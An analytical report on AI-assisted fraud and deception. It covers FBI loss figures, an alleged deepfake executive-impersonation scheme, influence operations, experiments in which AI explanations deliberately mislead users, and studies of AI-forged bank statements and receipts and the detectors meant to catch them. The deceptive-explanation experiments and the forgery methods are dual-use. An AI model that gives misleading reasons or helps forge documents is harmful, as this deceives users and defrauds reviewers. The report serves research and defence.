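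The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. That doesn't mean AI makes a given fraud more profitable. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the average loss across all investment complaints, with or without AI, was about $118,500.

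The table compares losses over three years for crimes in which AI might be expected to help. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a trusted contact, such as an executive or supplier, to get a payment. The AI-related figures for that crime and for romance scams come from SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026).

| Type of crime | 2023 losses | 2024 losses | 2025 losses | AI-related part of 2025 losses |
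|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | More than $30 million |
| Confidence and romance scams | $0.65 billion | $0.67 billion | $0.93 billion | $19 million |
| All reported crime | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | $893 million |

Reported losses have grown quickly, but the AI-related part is too small to explain most of the growth. Investment fraud losses rose by about $4.1 billion in two years. Even if all the AI-related investment losses came on top of what fraudsters would have stolen anyway, they would account for only about 15 per cent of that rise. Losses from business email compromise, which voice cloning ought to make much easier, rose by only 3 per cent over the same period. Complaints about phishing and spoofing, the crimes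 at the centre of the 2018 forecast, fell by more than a third. Better filters or changes in what people report could be hiding a larger effect from AI.

Criminals may have other sources of cheap labour. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes these scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force human trafficking victims to run them. A group that pays its workers little or nothing saves less by automating their conversations.

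The AI figures also depend on what victims know. In its tables, the FBI uses "AI Related" as a label added to complaints that already have a crime type. iTnews describes these as complaints that referenced AI. A victim who doesn't realise a voice was cloned has no reason to mention it. The label could also cover frauds that didn't use AI, such as a fake investment in an "AI trading system". According to iTnews, the FBI thinks its figures could be too low.

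### The alleged $129 million impersonation scheme

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over an alleged scheme to impersonate company executives and lawyers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police had arrested two of them in Spain and one in the United Kingdom, and extradition requests were pending. No court has convicted the men on these charges, which lawyers for one of them deny, according to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* by the technology consultant Heaton (2026).

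*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how prosecutors say the scheme worked. An employee in a company's accounting department would receive an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the defendants used AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. They then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated. The fake lawyer told the employee to wire money to accounts around the world, and the group converted it into cryptocurrency. The alleged victims include hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a financial technology company in the United Kingdom.

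In the alleged scheme, AI imitated a known person. That is much more ordinary than "super intelligence", the Justice Department's name for the technology, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. Most of the rest of the scheme needed no AI, because fraudsters could already send false emails, invent secret deals and launder money. One defendant allegedly played British lawyers using a handwritten script. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a summary of the department's announcement, the script included wording to discourage employees from talking to colleagues.

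Two commentators argue that this human part mattered most. Heaton blames payment procedures that allowed a convincing voice to authorise a transfer. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, thinks the fake lawyer's most effective line was the one that gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone. Both are right that a company could have stopped such a fraud without detecting a deepfake, for example by calling the law firm on a number it already had. But this doesn't make the AI unimportant. An employee who doubts an email may want to hear the boss's voice, which was a reasonable check when voices were hard to copy. If the allegations are true, AI made that check part of the deception. AI would have added much less to the lawyer's call, because most employees wouldn't know the lawyer's voice.

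Most of the attempts also appear to have failed. Prosecutors say the men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The six losses listed in the announcement total about $31.9 million by Bot Mutiny's arithmetic, an average of about $5.3 million. If those six are typical, a total of $129 million would mean about 24 victims, or at most around 1 per cent of the targets. Payments this large can make a fraud very profitable even at that success rate. The public accounts do not show how many targets received an AI-generated call, so nobody can yet work out how much the imitation raised the success rate.

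### What do laboratories report about influence operations?

AI companies also publish accounts of covert influence operations, in which people use their models to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, described five operations with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. OpenAI rated their impact on a six-step scale and put none above the second step, which covers activity on several platforms with no sign of spread into real communities. It concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts, including deciding when each should comment or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral.

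This fits the objection that attention is scarcer than content, but both reports predate the current generation of models. Hackenburg and colleagues, citing a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic among other sources, note that political campaigns and covert operations reportedly now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, not just to write posts. AI did best in conversation in their experiments, but participants were paid to stay for about a quarter of an hour, and a fake account has to keep a stranger interested without paying.

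The companies' reports are also limited evidence about reach. A company can see what an operator asks its model to write, but it has to infer who read the result and whether it changed their minds. It can't see what operators do with downloadable models on their own computers. It also has a commercial interest in finding that misuse of its products achieved little.

### What do the figures miss?

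A successful deception is less likely to be counted than a failed one, because people who don't know they have been deceived don't report it. The FBI says its agents notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and that 78 per cent of them had been unaware of the fraud. The same is true of covert persuasion, where people may remember only that they changed their minds.

The New York case points to another gap. The FBI's count for 2025 includes just over $30 million of AI-related losses from business email compromise, yet prosecutors say one group took $129 million between 2024 and 2026. Some of that money came from foreign companies, some was lost in other years, and victims may have reported the losses as another type of crime. Still, if the allegations are accurate, some companies may well have failed to report their losses or to realise that AI was involved.

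Estimates of total losses from AI-related fraud depend heavily on assumptions about the unlabelled cases. If AI played a part in a tenth of the losses that the FBI did not label as AI-related, the total for 2025 would be about $2.9 billion instead of $893 million. Even a complete count would include money that the same criminals could have stolen without AI, by email and telephone. To measure what AI adds, researchers would need to know how often similar attempts succeed without it. That rate can't be calculated from complaint records, which contain only the attempts that someone reported.

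## Can an AI's explanation mislead the person it is meant to help?

An AI system's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, whether the model made an error or somebody deliberately made the explanation misleading. Many designers had hoped that explanations would help users catch errors. Deception is easier to study when researchers know that an answer is wrong and can see whether people accept it, and several teams have studied explanations this way.

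### Why did people expect explanations to help?

Researchers first developed explanation methods for specialised systems that gave an answer and little else. Suppose a lending system rejects an applicant and lists low income as the main reason. A loan officer who knows the applicant earns a good salary can see that something has gone wrong.

This check works only if the listed reasons reflect how the system reached its answer and the user thinks about them, and neither is certain with a chatbot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot's explanation usually just argues that the answer is correct. Users may also judge an explanation by how fluent or expert it sounds. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed replies, so training models on people's preferences produces models that justify almost everything,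 including their errors.

Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and showed them a chatbot's reply to each. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct replies from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent, and with wrong replies from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. The larger gain for correct replies favours explanations, but they also increased agreement with wrong replies, which they were supposed to prevent.

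Some people also have reasons to mislead on purpose. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, gave the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan to someone they dislike, then blames the AI system and makes up an explanation. In an early test, they showed people film reviews that a program had labelled as positive or negative, with the words behind each label highlighted. Participants' agreement with the labels averaged 3.74 out of 5 for genuine results and 3.58 for deceptive ones.

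### What does a false reason add to a false label?

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment. Each of 1,192 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements (23,840 observations) from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After rating each statement, they saw feedback from an AI system and could change their rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason.

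The reasons came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which completed sentences beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". Danry and colleagues selected and checked the reasons, so participants saw some of the better ones. The table gives the estimated effects of deceptive feedback on belief in headlines, in points on the five-point scale.

| Deceptive feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
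|---|---|---|
| Label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Extra effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Label and explanation together | +1.03 | −2.44 |

The label alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the total in both columns, so most of the damage came from people accepting an AI system's verdict without being given a reason. Adding a reason made the damage considerably worse.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is the finding in the paper's title, but Danry and colleagues had not preregistered that comparison, and the difference may partly result from the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

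For trivia, deceptive labels had large effects, but adding explanations had no detectable further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less attached to their beliefs about trivia and don't need a reason to change their minds. At least one trivia item was also faulty. The paper's main example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

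People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after receiving one, perhaps because they were overconfident.

People believed false headlines less when the explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. An explanation is invalid if its conclusion could be false even when its reasons are true. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 called this true because the organisation was launching a national bus tour, but a bus tour wouldn't show that the headline was right. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, which is about as much as explanations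 had added. For true headlines, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Danry and colleagues concluded that teaching logic and critical thinking could make people more resistant to misleading explanations. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since they didn't train anyone. Logic also doesn't help against a valid argument that starts from an invented fact.

### Changing only the explanation

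Danry and colleagues' participants saw different labels as well as different reasons, but in Fan and colleagues' threat model the adversary can change only the explanation. Their examples are a hospital's decision-support tool and a financial assistant. An adversary might get control through the settings for the tool's explanations, its training, or other software that handles the text before the user sees it.

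An adversary who can change only the explanation needs the model to be wrong already, and someone who can rewrite an explanation could often rewrite the answer too. Keeping the answer fixed is useful in an experiment, though. If two groups see the same wrong answer with different explanations, any difference in their trust must come from the explanations.

Fan and colleagues measure success with what they call the trust miscalibration gap. Users rate their trust in an answer from 1 to 7. For a question *q* and a style of explanation *s*, the gap is

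Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation

Suppose four people see a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer to a medical question and rate their trust at 6, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 5. Another four see the benign version and rate their trust at 5, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.5. The gap is +0.5.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the benign explanation came with the correct answer, so the gap compares trust in wrong answers with trust in right ones. A gap of zero is already a bad result because it means people trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answer more. But the gap doesn't show how much the persuasive style contributed. If the wrong answer in the example would have scored 4.8 with a plain explanation, the style added only 0.2 points.

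### How much did people trust wrong answers?

The experiment had 205 participants, recruited from an American university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Llama 3.3, a model that Meta released in 2024, wrote the explanations, which varied in four ways:

- *Reasoning:* seven types, including step-by-step argument, analogy and an admission of uncertainty.
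- *Evidence:* citations and statistics, a formal proof (only for mathematics and logic), or neither.
- *Tone:* neutral, empathetic or flattering.
- *Presentation:* plain text, or visual emphasis such as bold type and tables.

Fan and colleagues report that trust, rated on a seven-point scale, was nearly identical for wrong and right answers, at 4.53 and 4.59. These averages cover only the roughly 65 per cent of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation, so they mostly leave out people who recognised an error from their own knowledge. When participants relied on what they already knew, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher. This suggests that participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the difference is too small to offer much protection.

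The most trusted explanations of wrong answers resembled ordinary expert writing. Citations and statistics raised trust above the plain version in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or empathy. The most successful combination had a gap of +0.91, which is probably too high. There were 126 possible combinations, and each received only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average, so some will have large gaps by chance.

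Differences between types of question rest on far more data.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
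| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

Fan and colleagues think people defer to explanations when they can't check the answer themselves. This is plausible and fits the gap between easy and hard questions well. However, exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so people might prefer some of them without any explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, which deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, participants agreed with wrong replies more often than with correct ones even without an explanation. Tempting wrong options could also explain the positive gaps for medicine and business.

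### Which users were most vulnerable?

Participants without a bachelor's degree trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with a difference of 0.19 points. The difference was 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 for those with a master's. It was only 0.14 for people aged 18 to 24, compared with about 0.6 for those aged 45 to 64. The oldest group had the largest difference, 1.07, but only five members. Age and education may overlap, since many of the youngest participants were probably still studying for a degree.

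Fan and colleagues also list people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but by the study's own measure these participants were among the least vulnerable. They rated their trust in right answers at 5.78 on average and in wrong answers at 4.61, a far larger gap than most people showed. Because both ratings were relatively high, these participants could still be more likely to act on wrong answers if people act whenever their trust passes some fixed level.

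Participants' trust in the next answer averaged 4.1 after one detected error and about 2 after ten in a row. This may not mean that noticing errors made them more suspicious, because Fan and colleagues counted any rating of 1 to 3 as a detection. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row is likely to be sceptical anyway and to give an eleventh, whatever they have noticed.

They also report that runs of benign answers restored trust, which rose to 5.8 after ten in a row. But only ten of the 40 answers were correct, and the 40 appeared in random order, so a participant had less than one chance in 20 million of seeing all ten correct answers in a row. The runs must therefore be mainly runs of high ratings rather than of correct answers, which makes them weak evidence that good experiences repair trust. Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, and most participants' general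 opinion of AI did not change.

### Do people act on explanations they trust?

Fan and colleagues' participants risked nothing by giving a trust rating, since none had to take a medicine or make an investment. They also had little chance to check anything, because the survey software warned people who left the page and the researchers excluded nine who did so more than five times. This kept participants' attention on the task but discouraged them from looking up a citation.

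*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability. For each student, the researchers picked the correct answer given with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and GPT-4.5 then argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42 per cent of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 per cent after a one-line message that stated the wrong answer without a reason. A conversation is a stronger test than a written explanation because the model can reply to objections, but the result shows that AI arguments can change people's choices as well as their ratings.

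Ratings can also make people look more careful than they are. In another of the experiments, students had several conversations with an AI adviser and never learned the correct answers. Students whose adviser had been wrong every time rated it as wrong more often than students with a reliable adviser did, but they still accepted its final answer 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the reliable one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes similar behaviour among 77 people who used a chatbot that gave plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it most sometimes accepted false statements even after hesitating.

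Some of Jones and colleagues' results support the original hope for explanations. When students felt sure about a question and got no feedback, they accepted the adviser's answer 81 per cent of the time if it argued for the truth and 48 per cent if it argued for a falsehood. The truth had no such advantage when the adviser sent one-line messages, or on questions where students had little confidence. Reasons seem to give people something to test, provided they already know a little about the subject.

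Nobody in these experiments risked much by being wrong, and Jones and colleagues told students not to use outside sources. A patient facing surgery would have more reason to get a second opinion. The models, including GPT-3 and Llama 3.3, are also all out of date. An adversary who depends on existing errors has fewer opportunities with newer models because they make fewer mistakes, but they can probably also write more convincing reasons for the mistakes that remain.

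### What protects users?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the main remedies into those that encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. A good remedy should make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers before and after a change.

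| Change | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding source links to a bare answer | 78.2% → 68.2% | 67.2% → 73.4% | Kim and colleagues |
| Adding source links to an explained answer | 82.8% → 76.9% | 78.2% → 79.9% | Kim and colleagues |
| Giving arguments for and against, not just for | 58.0% → 46.9% | 74.0% → 67.7% | Palod and colleagues |
| Revealing the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser that is always wrong | 48% → 21% | Not tested | Jones and colleagues |

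Source links improved both figures, but people who had them still accepted most of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the reply was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they clicked on at least one link, compared with 24.2 per cent if they clicked on none. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

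The links in that experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. An adversary who controls the explanation could choose less helpful ones, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that merely including citations raises trust. They propose, but haven't tested, a separate system that would check every citation and figure in an explanation and mark each as verified or not.

Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Contradictions can help people catch careless errors, but a deliberate deceiver would try to avoid them.

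The test of opposing arguments comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Participants judged whether an AI system had correctly answered difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance exam, and could earn a bonus for judging correctly. Those who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. They judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 58.3 per cent for those who saw only supporting arguments and 53.8 per cent for those who saw no explanation. A group that read the model's full written reasoning also scored 60.4 per cent, but accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than the group that saw both sides.

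The results for opposing arguments are promising but weak. Each group had only 25 people, who made about 100 judgements of wrong answers between them, so even the 11-point difference in the table could be due to chance. The adversary in Fan and colleagues' threat model would also leave out the opposing case, so someone else's system would have to supply it.

Training people to recognise manipulation has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the AI system. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment on YouTube in which about 5.4 million people saw 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, at about five cents per view. Viewers got better at recognising those techniques, which included emotional language and scapegoating. That may not help much with AI explanations, since the most trusted ones in Fan and colleagues' experiment were calm and full of references.

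Short warnings have produced mixed results. In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief warnings reduced AI's effect on political attitudes without significantly lowering trust in AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial whose title states that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people became harder for AI to persuade after they role-played the training of a language model. Participants also learned more about AI, but this didn't explain their greater resistance. None of these studies tests whether people become better at rejecting wrong answers that come with plausible explanations.

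Feedback had the largest effect in the table. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon started to discount an adviser that was always wrong. For many real decisions, people get no such feedback or get it only years later, as with advice about a pension or a diet.

Feedback can also make people easier to mislead by showing them that an adviser is reliable. When an adviser had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 67 per cent of the students who had received feedback, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. A similar track record would help an adversary exploit the occasional errors of a normally accurate system.

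## Can reviewers still trust documents as evidence?

Reviewers rarely see the events they judge, so they rely on documents. A loan officer uses payslips, bank statements and tax forms to work out an applicant's income. An auditor checks the sales and costs in a company's accounts against invoices, receipts and bank statements. Employers ask for a receipt before they reimburse a meal.

A document is good evidence only if people making false claims have trouble producing one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for a loan and 50 of them overstate their income. All 950 honest applicants can supply genuine bank statements. If only 5 of the other 50 can get a convincing fake, then 955 applicants hand in statements that look right, and about 0.5 per cent of them are lying. If 40 can get one, the figure is about 4 per cent, which is little better than the 5 per cent the lender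 would face without asking for statements.

Faking a document used to take some skill or money. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that a convincing fake receipt once required photo editing or a paid online service, but a free image generator now makes one in under a minute. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, the "competence barrier has eroded". This change matters most to reviewers who judge a document by how it looks.

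### What three loan reviewers noticed

For their October 2026 study, Ren and colleagues started with 47 genuine PDFs that 12 institutions, including banks and employers, had issued to one person. AI agents replaced that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants, and left every amount, date and balance unchanged. This produced 134 forged files in three packages.

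The three reviewers were freelancers who had worked as underwriters (who decide whether to approve a loan) or loan processors. Each received one package, with instructions to do an ordinary review and record any problems, including doubts about authenticity. They knew the work was for research. One skipped two files, which left 132 judgements.

The reviewers marked 115 files as clear, 15 as suspicious and 2 as lacking information. Ren and colleagues compared the reviewers' reasons with the changes the agents had made. A reason was based on an actual edit in 14 cases (10.6 per cent), which were 12 of the suspicious files and both of those lacking information. The reviewers' doubts about the other three suspicious files concerned a large transfer, an empty account and some very small tax amounts, all of which were in the originals.

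All 14 well-founded concerns came from numbers that should have matched but didn't. Nine were about conflicting account numbers within a single file, three about a taxpayer number that differed between forms, and two about a letter whose account number didn't match the applicant's brokerage statement. No reviewer identified an edit by its appearance. Reviewers complained that transactions looked cropped or backgrounds looked inconsistent in seven savings statements, but the genuine statements look the same.

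| Mismatched numbers in the file | Judgements | Concerns that traced to an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between this file and others | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The editing produced the mismatches as by-products, and Ren and colleagues knowingly left them in, so reviewers could have found something in 101 of the 132 files. They mostly missed mismatches that required comparing one document with another, perhaps because they had little reason to be thorough. A lender's own staff might check more carefully than these reviewers, who each earned $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows between one and four minutes per file.

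The study had only three reviewers, so its figure of 10.6 per cent is not a detection rate for the profession. Each reviewer saw a different package, so their skill cannot be separated from the difficulty of the files. Without genuine files as controls, the study also cannot show how often the same people would doubt an honest applicant. One reviewer reported labelling mistakes and sent in a corrected sheet, which changed 18 ratings from suspicious to clear. Ren alone decided which concerns traced to an edit, and the authors work for Scam.ai, a company that develops tools for detecting forged documents. The finding about appearance is more reliable than the percentage, because anyone with the originals can confirm that the supposed visual flaws were there before the edits.

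### Can people see the difference?

Other experiments have asked people to judge documents by sight, with very different results. In *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image model, to alter details such as totals and dates in more than 3,000 receipts and business forms. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that people correctly identified the fakes 50.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The image model did worse and classified nearly 85 per cent of its own fakes as genuine.

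People did much better in an experiment described in *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Thirty participants rated the realism of 935 receipts generated with the older GPT-4o and 300 genuine ones on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI-generated receipts averaged 2.60 and the genuine ones 4.47. If a rating of 3 or below counts as a detection, the participants caught 77 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the genuine receipts. These rates depend on the cut-off, because participants were not asked whether each receipt was fake. If a rating of 4 also counted, they would have caught 93 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the genuine receipts.

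The difference probably comes more from the fakes than from the people. GPT-4o generated entire receipts, some with placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA". GPT-Image-2 is newer and changed only parts of genuine documents, so its chance-level result is a better guide to an altered bank statement today. The experiments are also not fully independent, because the loan study shares all four of its authors with *When the Forger Is the Judge* and three with *GPT4o-Receipt*.

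Some specialists think people exaggerate the danger. A contributor to guidance from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, had yet to see a convincing AI-generated receipt, although a convincing one could have gone unnoticed. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* offers firmer evidence from tests of image models. The models could imitate the general look of an identity document but not its materials and security features, so a forensic examination would expose the fake. However, examiners can't check the physical materials of a bank statement that arrives as a PDF.

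### How good are automatic detectors?

Zhang and colleagues also showed the same receipts to five general-purpose AI models and asked whether each image was AI-generated. The last column of the table adds a calculation for an employer, using an invented rate of one fake in every 1,000 receipts.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged | Actual fakes per 100 flagged receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
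| 30 people | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.7 |

Claude catches most fakes, but when genuine receipts greatly outnumber them, most of the receipts it flags would be genuine. If 100 of 100,000 receipts were fake, it would catch 97 of them but also flag about 7,000 genuine ones. That many false alarms is tolerable if a flag leads to a quick automatic check against payment records, but not if it leads to an accusation.

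Zhang and colleagues attribute the best models' success largely to arithmetic errors in the fake receipts. The image generator drew numbers without calculating them, so the prices often didn't add up to the total. Participants had little chance of noticing, because they spent a median of 14 seconds on each image and were asked only about its appearance. On a score that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged receipts that were fake, Claude got 0.975 and the participants got 0.852. The errors can't fully explain Claude's result, since the researchers estimate that it would still get 0.918 if every receipt added up. They expect this clue to become less useful as image generators improve.

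Specialised detectors look for statistical traces that editing or generation leaves in an image. Many were trained on older forgeries or on photographs of ordinary scenes. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested two established detectors, TruFor and DocTamper, on receipts and forms in which AI had changed numbers, and both performed far worse than on older forgeries. On the GPT-Image-2 fakes in *When the Forger Is the Judge*, the same two detectors scored 0.599 and 0.585, which ChannelNews describes as only marginally better than the human result.

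*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to detect fake documents than fake photographs. The researchers used the same AI models to make both kinds of fake, and adjusted each detector to wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine images. One of the stronger detectors caught 73 per cent of the fake photographs but only 59 per cent of the fake documents. In a larger test with equal numbers of real and fake documents, the best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2 per cent accuracy. A detector that the researchers trained on documents reached 85.3 per cent.

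Even that detector did badly on documents that began as computer files, as bank statements and payslips often do. It was right 65.6 per cent of the time on one AI model's edits and 50 per cent on another's, while none of the nine existing detectors did better than 51.1 per cent on either. In the loan study, the agents edited the PDFs themselves, not pictures of them, so a detector built for images may have nothing to examine.

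High scores can also depend on conditions that rarely hold outside a test. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five specialised detectors on a benchmark of 12,095 images, including receipts, tables and posters. The best detector caught 81 per cent of the AI-generated images, but almost none after ordinary JPEG compression, which many websites apply automatically. All the generated images were PNG files, a format that loses no detail, while some of the real ones were JPEGs, so the detector may partly have been telling file types apart. A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, caught 85 per cent of the fake receipts and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the genuine ones, but caught only 7 per cent of the fake tables.

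### What do the expense-fraud figures show?

AppZen, a company that sells software for checking expense claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025. By mid-May 2026, AI-generated receipts made up 70.8 per cent. Gaetano (2026) notes in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* that people previously used templates from disreputable websites. Corbeels (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* that AI-generated receipts first outnumbered fakes made from these templates in April 2026.

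That is good evidence that people who fake receipts have changed their tools, but, as Corbeels points out, it doesn't show how much fraud there is. If AppZen's software flags 100 template fakes one month and, a year later, 71 AI-generated fakes and 29 from templates, the AI share rises from 0 to 71 per cent while the number of fakes stays the same. The share could also rise because the software got better at recognising AI-generated images. It leaves out fakes the software missed, and it would be the same whether one receipt in 50 were fake or one in 50,000. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief says fakes are still "an extremely small percentage" of the receipts employees submit.

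The sums were modest. AppZen counted 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies over some 14 months, with claims totalling $148,143, or about $100 per receipt and $850 per company. One person accounted for $12,900 of fake claims. Older template fakes averaged $182, and AppZen's technology chief believes employees now keep their claims small so that companies will approve them automatically. The drop also fits the cost model of fraud, in which cheaper fakes make smaller frauds worthwhile. The $148,143 total doesn't measure losses, because it leaves out undetected fakes and companies that don't use AppZen, and includes claims that employers may have refused to pay once the software flagged them.

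A survey for Emburse, another seller of expense software, suggests a much bigger problem. Forty per cent of American respondents and 29 per cent of British ones admitted using AI to make a fake receipt. According to PYMNTS, 19 per cent of the American respondents had invented a purchase, 15 per cent had inflated a real one, and 6 per cent had replaced a lost receipt for a real purchase. These answers are hard to reconcile with AppZen's average of about four offenders per client company. Either detection software misses nearly all the fakes, or the survey attracted unusual respondents or inaccurate answers. Neither Emburse nor AppZen has published enough to show which explanation is right, and both benefit if employers are worried.

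### Checks that don't rely on appearance

The most direct remedy is to ask whoever issued the document. A bank can confirm a balance to a lender or, with the applicant's permission, send the account data itself. Ren and colleagues recommend independent evidence of this kind when a decision depends on where a document came from. The lender then no longer relies on the applicant's copy, so even a perfect-looking forgery gains the applicant nothing. Confirmation takes time, and the reviewer has to find the issuer's contact details independently, because those on a forged document may also be false.

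Confirming a document with its issuer also fails when the issuer is part of the fraud. *Journal of Accountancy* warns that a language model can generate a long trail of documents for a "ghost vendor", a supplier that exists only on paper. An auditor who writes to that supplier for confirmation will hear back from the fraudster. Evidence that the goods arrived would be more useful.

Electronic invoicing replaces PDF and scanned invoices with structured data, which the supplier's accounting software sends to the customer's software, in some countries through a government platform. Italy has required most domestic businesses to invoice this way since 2019. A fraudster would have to break into somebody's system to alter an invoice on its way to the customer or to send a fake one in a real supplier's name. But a genuine supplier can still send a valid invoice for work it never did.

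For expenses, PYMNTS recommends matching receipts to the records of company payment cards. This exposes an invented purchase or an inflated price however realistic the receipt looks, but it doesn't work for cash purchases, which leave no card record. It also doesn't show what a purchase was for. More than a quarter of the American employees in the Emburse survey admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses, and a card record would support many of those claims.

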